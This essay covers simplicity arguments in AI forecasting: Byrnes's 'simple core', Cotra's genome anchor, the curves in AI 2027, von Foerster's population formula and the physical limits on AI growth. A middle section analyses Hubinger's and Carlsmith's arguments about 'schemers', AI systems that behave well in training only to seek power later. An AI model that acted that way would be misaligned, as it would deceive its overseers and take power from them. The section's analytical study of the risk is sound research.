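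Several forecasts depend on whether McCarthy is right. If he is, human-level AI should come from a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning. Superhuman AI would be much better than people at designing its successors, so progress might suddenly speed up past the human level. Researchers might also understand their designs well enough to prove in advance that the systems were safe. If the mind is instead a box of tools, progress should be gradual, and the systems would probably be too complicated for such proofs.

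This question differs from the one that AIXI answers because it concerns efficient learners. Salamon and colleagues note that ideal general learners fit easily in 100 lines of Python, provided they have infinite computing power. They count this as some evidence of a simple structure, but it doesn't show whether an equally general learner could run on a real computer. David Wolpert and William Macready proved that, averaged over all possible problems, no learning algorithm does better than any other. An algorithm that works on many real problems must therefore exploit some regularity that those problems share, so intelligence can have a compact core only if the world has regularities that a compact algorithm can exploit.

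Animals provide a more direct test. If intelligence rests on general principles, evolution could increase it by adding copies of existing brain structures. If it is a collection of tricks, no small mutation should help much, just as no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan phone book would produce the second half. Larger brains do correlate with greater intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. Complex learning also evolved separately in cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses), crows, parrots, elephants and primates.

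Other evidence favours the box of tools. People are excellent at seeing and finding their way but struggle with long mental arithmetic, which suggests that they use old, specialised abilities to imitate a general one. The evidence from the history of culture is mixed, since the scientific method is a general improvement and potato farming is a special trick. Salamon and colleagues conclude that the evidence only "weakly" favours a simple core. The comparison with brain size is even weaker evidence about total length, because "more of the same" is a short instruction however long the description of the smaller brain was.

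### Byrnes's "simple(ish) core"

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) makes the much bolder claim that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that large language models lack. He thinks their developers make up for its absence with enormous amounts of computing and engineering.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with around six layers. For anyone who doubts this view of the cortex, he points out that the design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome. Not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet people with the same human brain design later invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes infers that a truly general AI wouldn't need a separate research project for robotics or industrial design, because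 a copy of it could work out how to do the job, as a person does.

He expects that once an AI of this kind does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas he says the corresponding figure in the scenario *AI 2027* is in the millions. He expects the transition to take at most two years, and guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch.

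The genome's size supports this less than it seems to. Its 775 megabytes set an upper limit on the inherited instructions, leaving aside what the egg cell contributes, but that much text would fill about 258,000 pages at 3,000 characters a page. A brain design could fit in the genome and still be far too complicated to count as simple. Byrnes's argument therefore depends on the cortex being uniform, which is an old subject of dispute. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts the view that the brain is a messy collection of evolved mechanisms with the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis, which it traces to Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has much the same architecture throughout.

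### Short to write down, slow to find

In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, one critic denies that a simple core would make progress fast. The critic argues that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, yet researchers still needed many years to get from that core to today's models.

We can't infer from a program's length how long people will need to find it, since they may have little idea where to start. The history of the field supports this. Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists six landmark discoveries on the way to modern language models, from neural networks (1950s) to models that reason at length before they answer (2024). Each takes a few pages to explain, but finding all six took about seventy years.

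Byrnes agrees that the discovery could take a long time, and guesses 5 to 25 years. He points out that elegant ideas can be very hard to find. For example, people were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data before the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. Byrnes expects language models to help with the discovery only as research aids, like search engines and programming tools.

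He forecasts a sudden jump after the discovery. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, so they become useful early, but he thinks they then run out of human abilities to imitate. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in Go. He thinks any obstacle that could keep it from superintelligence would already have kept it from doing anything impressive.

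The critic expects weaker versions to come first, probably combined with language models and running on huge computers. In the critic's view, someone would use a much larger cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Go is also a less helpful example than Byrnes suggests, because Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. The critic estimates that a system like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times more computing to go from a skilled player's level to far beyond the best human. In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, another commenter observes that neuroscientists still have not found the brain's core algorithm, "if that's even a thing".

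I think the critics are right that a short core doesn't imply fast progress. If the core fits on a few pages, anyone who obtains those pages can copy it, and keeping it secret will be difficult. But we can't infer from its length how soon people will find it, how many refinements it will need or how much computing it will use. Byrnes has to rely on his views about the brain to answer those questions.

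### Does a simple core make a creator probable?

A reader of Yudkowsky's *Occam's Razor* thought that a simple key to intelligence would make an intelligent god quite probable. The reader was addressing Yudkowsky, who seemed to believe in such a key, but the argument is awkward for anyone who believes in one.

Part of the answer is that "simple" means different things to an engineer and to someone setting a prior. At 3,000 characters a page, the critic's 30-page guide is about 720,000 bits long. To an engineer, that would be a very short recipe for intelligence, and a small team could work through it in a week. But the halving rule gives it a prior weight of 2^(−720,000). If the laws of physics take 500 bits, Yudkowsky's illustrative figure, their weight is 2^719,500 times greater. Someone can therefore expect a compact core in Byrnes's sense and still give a creator a negligible prior.

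The dilemma is more serious for anyone who thinks the core takes only a few hundred bits. Even then, the core specifies a learner, which doesn't begin with the answers. Byrnes says his superintelligence might have to spend a day reading about cryptocurrency before it understood the subject better than any human expert. A creator who existed before any world couldn't learn this way, because there would be nothing to read.

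A theist can partly answer this by saying that before creation there were no museums, so God didn't have to know when any of them opened. The remaining facts would be mostly mathematical, and a short program with unlimited time could work out a great many of them, including what various laws of physics would produce. This is a coherent account of a very well-informed creator, but one that finds things out rather than having always known everything. Because it is a program, it also couldn't answer every halting question.

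The creator also needs a goal, and the goal has to lead to our world. Let *C* be the length of the learner, *G* the length of its goal, and *D* the number of bits still needed to pick out our laws of physics once we know both. If the laws on their own take *P* bits, the creator hypothesis is shorter than the bare laws only when

*C* + *G* + *D* < *P*.

Suppose *C* is 300, *G* is 50 and *P* is 500. The creator alone takes 350 bits, so the reader is right that it starts out more probable than our laws. But specifying the laws as well takes another *D* bits. If we can infer nothing about the laws from the goal, *D* is also 500, and the total is 850 bits, 350 more than the laws take on their own. If the goal narrows down the laws enough to reduce *D* to 100, the total is 450 bits, 50 fewer than the laws take on their own.

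Someone who believes that a very short program can produce intelligence should therefore take a creator seriously as a starting hypothesis. Whether the creator remains probable depends on *D*, and theists have not agreed on a value for it. This reasoning also doesn't support a mind without limits, because the short program it starts from is for a learner with limits.

AI forecasters don't face the same complexity penalty, because people would build a superintelligence inside a world that physics already describes. Their forecasts need the core program for intelligence to be short enough for people to find, which is a much weaker requirement than a high prior probability.

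### Turning a genome into a training cost

Forecasters have also used description length to estimate how much computing advanced AI will need. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated a long draft report that estimated when companies would be able to afford "transformative" AI, which she associated with a rise in world economic growth from about 3% to 30% a year. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, measured training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and took her estimates from six comparisons with biology:

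| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training cost (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computing a brain does by age 32 | 10^28 |
| Neural network, short tasks | Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10^31 |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3×10^33 |
| Neural network, medium tasks | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3×10^34 |
| Neural network, long tasks | Brain-sized network, feedback within months or years | 10^38 |
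| Evolution | Computing by all nervous systems since the first | 10^41 |

For the genome anchor and the neural network anchors, she used the formula

training cost = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α.

*F* is the number of operations the model performs in one subjective second, the equivalent of a second of human thought. *H* is the "effective horizon", roughly the amount of experience needed to determine whether a change in the model's behaviour was an improvement. *P* is the number of parameters, and *KP*^α estimates how many stretches of experience a model of that size needs. Cotra took *K* and α from the behaviour of existing systems.

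Cotra used the size of the human genome to set *P*. She put the genome at 750 megabytes and assumed one parameter per byte, which gives 7.5×10^8 parameters. She reasoned that evolution searched among small genomes that code for large brains, and that human researchers might be able to do the same. She set *F* at about 10^16, ten times her estimate for the brain. She gave *H* a range of 1 to 32 years, with an average of about 5, because evolution needed whole lives to test an ability such as learning new skills quickly.

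Five years is about 1.6×10^8 seconds, so each stretch of experience takes about 1.6×10^24 operations. Her median of 3×10^33 operations would cover nearly two billion stretches, or between two and three per parameter.

The conversion from bytes to parameters is the weakest step. A genome holds instructions for growing a learner, while a network's parameters store what it learned in training, so one byte of genome need not be equivalent to one parameter. Cotra allowed for the conversion being off by a factor of 1,000 in either direction, and noted that a more careful estimate would account for how much of the genome concerns the brain.

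She was sceptical of the anchor herself. An ordinary network performs between 1 and 100 operations per parameter at each step, but this one would need millions. Researchers would have to design most of the computation by hand, which would require a much better understanding of how the genome builds a brain. Even if suitable parameters existed, current training methods might not find them.

Cotra checked the anchor against mice. A mouse's genome is about as long as ours, so under the anchor a mouse-level learner would also have 7.5×10^8 parameters. At 10^11 operations per second and an hour of experience per parameter, training it would take 2.7×10^23 operations, which she estimated would cost 2.25 million dollars. Researchers could easily have afforded that in 2020, but they had no model that could learn a complex new game within minutes of experience. She took this as substantial evidence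 against the anchor.

We can infer little from the genome's small size about how much computing it takes to train human-level AI. Byrnes, like Cotra, appeals to that small size, but he expects human-level AI to need a thousandth of the computing that language models used in 2022. He puts GPT-4's training at 2×10^25 operations, so his figure is about 2×10^22. Cotra's genome anchor is 150 billion times higher.

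### How the forecast looks now

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander judged that the premises of Cotra's report were impressively correct but its forecast was about twenty years too late. The genome anchor explains little of that error. Cotra said the neural network anchors influenced her most, and the genome anchor's median lies between their medians for short and medium tasks, so removing it would probably have changed the overall forecast very little.

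Still, the anchor's figure looks far too high for what useful AI requires. In 2020 Cotra described code-prediction models as a little useful for routine programming. By late 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and nobody has trained a model with anything like 3×10^33 operations. The anchor assumed that researchers would have to repeat evolution's search for an efficient learner, judging each attempt over years of experience. Developers instead trained models on human text, which produced a great deal of ability with far less computation. Because they took a different route, their success doesn't refute the idea that a learner can have a compact recipe.

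Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* notes that Cotra divided 90% of her confidence among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. If Alexander is right about the dates, the error was in the other direction. David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter whom Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*, suggested a possible reason. Cotra estimated how far human technology lagged behind biology by comparing such things as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons depended little on the state of AI algorithms in 2020, and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

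*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* makes the more general criticism that multiplying rough guesses fails when nobody understands one of the quantities, because that guess could be wrong by any amount. The method works well when each guess is off by a factor of about two, since the product of five such guesses is typically off by a factor of less than five. But the number of parameters that corresponds to a genome seems to be a quantity nobody understands, because we can measure the genome exactly and still not know what to compare it with.

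### Would training favour simple goals?

A third use of description length is to predict what goals an AI system would have. Some researchers worry about "schemers", systems that behave well in training only to gain power later. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has argued that training may favour schemers because it favours simplicity. Almost any long-term goal gives a system a reason to scheme, so training could produce a schemer with the simplest of a huge range of goals. A system that sincerely pursues what its developers intended must have that particular goal, which may be complicated.

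In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, part of a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this argument and finds the advantage very small. He first distinguishes two measures of simplicity. Hubinger measures how long the network's algorithm would be if rewritten in a language such as Python, which brings back the problem of choosing a language. Carlsmith prefers to count how many of the network's own parameters the algorithm uses, since training has to work with those. A network that uses fewer parameters for its goal has more left for earning reward.

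The length of a goal in English is a poor guide to how many parameters a network needs to represent it. "Be honest" is only two words, but honesty takes many parameters to represent. Carlsmith estimates an upper limit on how many parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average. A schemer whose goal took only one parameter would save at most 999,999, or about a millionth of the model's parameters.

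Even that is too generous, because a schemer must also understand honesty in order to fake it. Both systems already have the concept in their model of the world, so the goal only has to refer to it. A command like `import` really does make a program short when the library already exists, as it does in a trained network. Nobody had shown that the library needed for the theist's `import Mind` existed.

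Pointing to a complicated concept need not take more parameters than pointing to a simple one. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Someone who understands both can pursue either. If a network stored its concepts in a numbered list with the simplest first, pleasure might be number 15, which takes 4 bits, and *wabi-sabi* number 125,355, which takes 17. Even with 2^50 concepts on the list, 50 bits would be enough on average. At one parameter per bit, pointing to a simpler concept saves at most about 50 parameters, one twenty-billionth of the model.

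Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on why training prefers simplicity. If it does so because spare parameters can be used to increase reward elsewhere, 50 out of a trillion will make no noticeable difference. But under the halving rule, 50 bits would make the simpler goal about 10^15 times more probable. Mingard and colleagues found something close to that rule in small networks with random parameters, and Carlsmith mentions this line of work without investigating it in depth. Their finding doesn't establish that the rule applies to the goals of large trained models. If it did apply, the schemer's extra reasoning about when to behave and when to defect would also count, and that could easily take more than 50 bits.

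Experiments from 2026 make it even harder to predict what is simple for a network. Qiu and colleagues' larger language models had shorter codes, so counting parameters can rank models' complexity in the wrong order. Finzi and colleagues' networks learned the short rule behind their rows of cells only when they had enough computing power. Neither team studied goals, but their results suggest that a goal that can be stated briefly could still be hard for training to reach. This is especially so if acting on the goal takes many steps of reasoning, because a network has only a fixed number of layers to compute each step of its output.

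Carlsmith also checks what the simplicity argument predicts. Suppose "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal for a system that understood the world. If training strongly favoured simplicity and nothing else mattered, a system trained to collect gold coins should end up wanting hydrogen. He doubts that it would, and most stories about schemers give them goals closer to their training, such as collecting gold for ever. Someone could reply that training makes familiar goals easier to represent, but then it would also make the developers' intended goal easier to represent, since that goal is presumably very familiar by then.

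People sometimes confuse this argument with one that counts how many possible minds would be dangerous. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares such counting to the creationist claim that proteins are too improbable to have evolved. Creationists who make this claim overlook that evolution builds new proteins from old ones. The proteins for seeing red and green, for instance, are about 96% alike. Developers likewise start from existing models and human data rather than picking at random from all possible minds. Gyges accepts that careless developers could still produce something disastrous, but denies that the number of bad possibilities makes this inevitable.

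That is a good objection to treating training as a random draw, but it doesn't refute Hubinger's argument, which relies on a preference for short descriptions. There are vastly more long descriptions than short ones, so a random draw would almost always produce a goal too intricate to state briefly, while a strong preference for simplicity would produce something like hydrogen.

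## Forecasts that ask why progress would stop

Some forecasters expect superhuman AI without claiming that intelligence has a compact core. They point out that AI has been improving quickly and ask why progress should stop. Theists ask much the same question when they call a limit on God's power arbitrary. So several of Alexander's readers wanted to know why he rejected God but took superintelligence seriously.

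Alexander answered that this was like asking why someone believes in ancient Romans but not in ghosts, since both are dead white people in sheets. Forecasters describe ordinary physical minds, whose simplicity is not at issue. They argue that AI will eventually become very capable if it keeps gaining abilities at its current rate. They don't bring in a superintelligence to explain something puzzling, as a person might bring in aliens to explain Napoleon.

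The forecast is therefore only as good as the trend. In one current example, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the results were at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

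This trend can't continue in a straight line for long. Another rise of 38.8 percentage points would take the score to about 80%, and one more would take it to 119%, which is impossible. An AI that scored 100% would have matched professionals on every project in the set, and the index couldn't measure any ability beyond that. The rise is good evidence that AI is becoming more capable, but no score on such a test could show that a mind has no limits.

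### Chiang and the ontological argument

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks some AI forecasts are closer to theology than Alexander allows. In a 2021 essay for the *New Yorker*, he compared the idea of an "intelligence explosion" with the ontological argument for God. Anselm of Canterbury, who devised that argument in the eleventh century, defined God as the greatest being anyone can conceive. He reasoned that God must exist, because a God who existed only in people's thoughts would be less great than a real one.

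When the mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, he too began with a definition. An ultraintelligent machine, he wrote, is one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the Oxford philosopher Ord (2026), quotes the passage.

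In *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Olsen says Chiang is criticising the worry that programs might keep improving themselves forever. The Mac Observer's *The Singularity* quotes Chiang asking how far anyone can optimise a system for every possible situation, including ones it has never encountered. He accepts that some improvement is possible, but says an intelligence explosion implies "essentially no limit" to it.

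The comparison with Anselm is unfair in one respect; Anselm tried to prove that God exists from the definition alone, while Good said only what would happen if somebody built the machine. But Good's argument leaves a gap, because a machine that designs better machines than people do may still be unable to improve much on itself. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points to some measure of ability, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The machine could keep improving forever and never gain more than 20 points.

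Chiang's objection has a gap too, because an explosion doesn't have to be endless. Ord says he isn't sure that anyone working on these models believes ability would become infinite. If AI rose to a thousand times human ability and then stopped permanently, Good would still have been right that it would leave us far behind. So Chiang gives a reason to doubt unlimited improvement, but to rule out an explosion he would have to show that the limit is low.

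### Would progress stop at the human level?

People who expect AI to go far beyond us often argue that it would be an odd coincidence if humans were already at the highest level any mind can reach. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, sees no good argument that humans are near the limit of what biology could produce, let alone what machines could reach. But he admits that he can't rule it out. People have often called some behaviour irrational and later found that it served a different goal quite well, so we may be closer to the best possible than we think.

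This reasoning resembles the argument that God has no arbitrary limits, since both start from the idea that a limit in one particular place needs explaining. But a reason to doubt that the limit is in one place only makes other places more likely, and isn't a reason to think there is no limit.

Suppose we have some scale of ability on which it makes sense to speak of ten times human level. Suppose also that the ceiling lies somewhere between human level and ten billion times human level, and that each of the ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in between is equally likely to contain it. Then the chances are:

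| Where the ceiling is | Probability |
|---|---|
| Less than 10 times human level | 10% |
| More than 10 times | 90% |
| More than 100,000 times | 50% |
| More than a billion times | 10% |
| Nowhere, because there is no ceiling | 0% |

The zero follows from assuming a ceiling somewhere in the range. If we add "no ceiling" as an eleventh, equally likely possibility, it gets about 9%, and the finite ceilings share the other 91%. This is the lottery objection that Draper and others raised against the unlimited God. It does little to weaken the AI forecaster's case, which requires only a high ceiling, but the theist's case requires that there be no ceiling.

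The even spread over orders of magnitude is a choice. If the ceiling were equally likely to be anywhere on an ordinary scale up to ten billion times human level, the chance of its being below ten times human level would be less than one in a billion, because nearly all of that range lies above ten. "Ten times human level" also has no agreed meaning. Ord gives the example of Elo ratings in chess, which are logarithms of a more basic measure of a player's strength. The same progress can look steady in Elo points and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

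A ceiling near human level also wouldn't be a coincidence if something about people caused it. An AI that learns mainly from human writing may run out of material once it has learned what people know how to write down, and Ord lists the supply of training data among the things that could end an explosion early. AlphaZero avoided this problem in Go by learning from its own games, since the rules determine who wins. This is harder for work that no simple rule can score. So the coincidence argument is good against a human-level ceiling on intelligence in general, but weaker against a ceiling on a particular way of building AI.

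### A population formula that ran to infinity

Some forecasters fit a formula to a trend and find that the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. In the most famous example, from 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The year came from the data, but according to Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

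In ordinary exponential growth, the population grows by the same percentage every year. Von Foerster's team supposed instead that the percentage rises as the population does, because people who can communicate also cooperate, and larger groups can do more to protect themselves from hazards. For a population N at time *t*, this gives

dN/dt = a₀ N^(1 + 1/k),

and the solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k.

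The formula divides by zero when *t* reaches t₀. The team fitted it to 24 estimates of the world's population between the time of Christ and 1958. They found K = 1.79×10^11, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The estimates typically differed from the formula by about 7%.

Because k is close to 1, the population roughly doubles whenever the remaining time halves. The formula gives 2.3 billion people with 80 years to go, 4.6 billion with 40 and 9.2 billion with 20. The remaining time can always halve again, so the population has no upper limit.

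The date has now passed, and there are a little over eight billion people. For mid-2023, the formula gives about 54 billion, while the real figure Yakovenko uses is 8.062 billion.

Time reported when the forecast appeared that von Foerster did not expect a literal infinity. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) treats the predicted date as a sign that a centuries-old pattern of growth was about to end, and notes that population began to depart from the formula within a few years of 1960. Yakovenko puts the break later, finding that this kind of growth lasted from about 1700 to 2000 and pointed to an infinity in 2030. But his uncorrected curve gives about 8.5 billion people for 2000, when the actual population was about 6.1 billion, so the departure must have begun well before then.

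To keep the population finite, Yakovenko adds a number τ to the formula:

N = C / √((t₀ − t)² + τ²).

With τ = 32 years, the denominator never reaches zero, and the population peaks at about 8.2 billion in 2030. The version that runs to infinity is shorter because it omits τ. Someone who preferred short formulas would have favoured it until the data counted against it, much as Adelstein favours an infinite universe over one of a stated width. But population growth had a real limit, and the formula needed τ to describe it.

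*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for distrusting von Foerster's law near its final date. It starts from an equation in which growth per person rises exponentially with population, and derives the law by replacing the exponential with a straight line. This approximation is good enough while the population is small, but it fails close to the date, when the population is too large. However, the exponential rises even faster than the line, so restoring it would only make the predicted population become infinite sooner. Whatever stopped the growth must be something the equation leaves out.

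Alexander (2019) describes the cycle behind the law, in which more people produce more technology and more technology supports more people. The cycle weakened when population growth slowed in the 1960s. He suggests that AI might restart it, because money could then buy researchers without anyone having to raise and educate them.

### The curves in *AI 2027*

Alexander also helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. One of the forecasting models behind it contains an infinity much like von Foerster's. The model uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a person an hour.

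The model begins with a horizon of 15 minutes that doubles in 4.5 months. In its "superexponential" version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The blogger and computational physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out what this implies. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.645 and so on, and this endless series adds up to only 45 months. If H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ the time the first doubling takes and α the fraction by which each doubling shortens, the horizon at time *t* is

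H = H₀ (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α)).

It becomes infinite when *t* reaches T₀/α. The growth looks like this, counting 2,000 working hours to the year:

| Doublings | Months from the start | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 minutes |
| 10 | 29.3 | 256 hours, or about six working weeks |
| 20 | 39.5 | 131 working years |
| 30 | 43.1 | 134,000 working years |
| No end | 45 | Infinite |

The starting horizon, H₀, has no effect on the date when the formula reaches infinity. As titotal points out, an AI that began with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon on the same day. After that day, the formula gives meaningless answers that involve the square root of a negative number.

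The model can still be useful, since a formula can describe the next few years well and fail later. Its makers use the curve only up to a threshold, which one of them set at a horizon of 1.5 months and another at 10 years, and they put less than half of their confidence in the superexponential version. But they need evidence that the curve describes the next few years well, and titotal thinks they have very little. He fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted closely, but one reaches an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reaches a few months.

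AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agrees that many different curves fit the data, but defends using one in which the time horizon reaches infinity. The time horizon compares AI with people, so an AI that could do everything people can do, however long the task, would by definition have an infinite horizon, even if it couldn't solve many harder problems. If the horizon starts at 15 minutes and reaches infinity with a finite amount of computing, it must at some point grow faster than an exponential.

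That argument is sound if AI eventually matches people at tasks of every length. But it doesn't show when the faster growth begins, or why each doubling should take 10% less time rather than 2%. The original write-up of the model also mentioned a possible exception, which is that an AI's horizon could stay finite even after it overtakes people if its success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, as theirs does.

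Ord takes a similar view of what an infinite horizon would mean. He compares the time horizon to the average time a machine runs before it makes a mistake. If the machine becomes perfectly reliable, that average goes to infinity, but its success rate only reaches 100%. Hutter had made the same point with chess. Suppose we score players from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. A program that improves from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 is approaching a ceiling. If we report 1/(1 − score) instead, the same program's result goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000 and grows without limit. Hutter thinks the original scale is more sensible.

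The infinite time horizon in *AI 2027* means that an AI would be reliable at the sorts of tasks METR tests, not that its mind would have no limits. Ord notes that such an AI might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

Fixing one error identified in titotal's critique made the forecast's median date for a "superhuman coder" nine months later. After all the corrections from titotal and another critic, plus a few of the team's own, Eli Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and his probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team still decided that it should have given the superexponential curve more weight.

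Its forecasts have since moved the other way. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that when the team began writing, the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, was close to the scenario's dates. By the end of 2025, his median for a related milestone, the "Automated Coder", was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028, and the project's next update shortened its timelines slightly again. Changes of a year or two matter a great deal to anyone who has to prepare for such an AI, but they have no bearing on whether the AI's abilities would have a limit.

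### What an infinity would require

Ord's main result concerns the conditions under which self-improving AI could follow one of these curves all the way up. Economists often write the growth of some ability A as

dA/dt = kA^r.

If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is even slightly more than 1, A becomes infinite in finite time. But the equation treats improvement as continuous, while real improvement comes in rounds. An AI has to design its successor, which has to go through training before it can design the next one.

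Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so ability stays finite. Ability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit.

In 1985 Solomonoff described a case that meets this condition. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on them take over the work of making them faster. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. This infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

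Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, because factories need time to make the chips. The first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, a total of 46.5 months. After that, the speed doubles once a month, so it multiplies by 4,096 in the following year but never becomes infinite. Someone who watched only the first five doublings could not tell this case from the one without a one-month minimum.

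Ord thinks it very unlikely that people or machines could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. He thinks it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over the research, settle into a much faster exponential rate, and finally level off. That would still be an intelligence explosion, and possibly a very dangerous one.

### How high the physical ceilings are

Physics sets some of the limits. An ordinary computer must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit, and the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that minimum in 1961. At room temperature, one joule, about the energy needed to lift an apple a metre, can erase at most about 3×10^20 bits.

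Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses Landauer's limit to estimate how much more energy-efficient chips could get. It assumes that one arithmetic operation erases about 10 bits, so a chip at the limit could do 3×10^19 operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 managed about 10^13, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement. Chips of the present design could improve only about a hundredfold. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, might in principle go beyond Landauer's limit.

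Forethought measures progress in "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were extra hardware. It gives these estimates of the room left for improvement:

| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Better software | About 12 |
| More efficient chips | About 6 |
| More chips, running on solar power collected on Earth | About 5 |
| More chips, running on all the Sun's energy | About 14 |

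The total is about 23 orders of magnitude with the energy available on Earth, or 32 with the Sun's whole output. Ord notes that our galaxy has about 200 billion stars, so capturing the energy of all of them would add roughly 11 more. Expansion on that scale would be slow, because nothing can travel faster than light.

The software figure is the least certain. Forethought starts from an estimate that a person learns everything they know with about 10^24 operations, and guesses that a future GPT-6 would need 10^29. That suggests a possible reduction of five orders of magnitude. The note then adds another 4 to 10 orders because human brains and education are far from ideal, and takes the middle of the resulting range. Forethought calls this rough research. But an error of a few orders of magnitude would hardly change the answer to whether AI could go well beyond its present level, because the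 total would still be enormous.

At one doubling a month, AI would use up even the largest total in just under nine years, because thirty-two orders of magnitude is about 106 doublings. Nobody could surround the Sun with solar panels that quickly, so growth would have to slow down much earlier.

Effective compute also differs from ability, because in some tasks extra computing soon stops helping. Perfect play at noughts and crosses is easy to learn, and Hutter points out that in a world containing only this game, nobody can be more intelligent than a perfect player. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) makes the same point about draughts, which researchers have solved.

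On other tasks, even a huge increase in computing can bring little improvement. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2017) reviews the argument that an unpredictable world limits what intelligence can achieve. Small errors in a weather forecast grow with time, and for many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead takes exponentially more measurements. If each extra day of a forecast needed ten times as much data and computing, using all 23 orders of magnitude available on Earth would extend the forecast by 23 days.

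Sotala accepts that these limits are real but observes that they don't show how close people are to them. People are very unlikely to be close in every field. Good forecasters need data that machines can collect and combine far faster than we can, and in many fields people get too little feedback to become experts at all. Sotala concludes that AI could improve substantially on human intelligence, and that we can't rule out this happening within a fairly short time.
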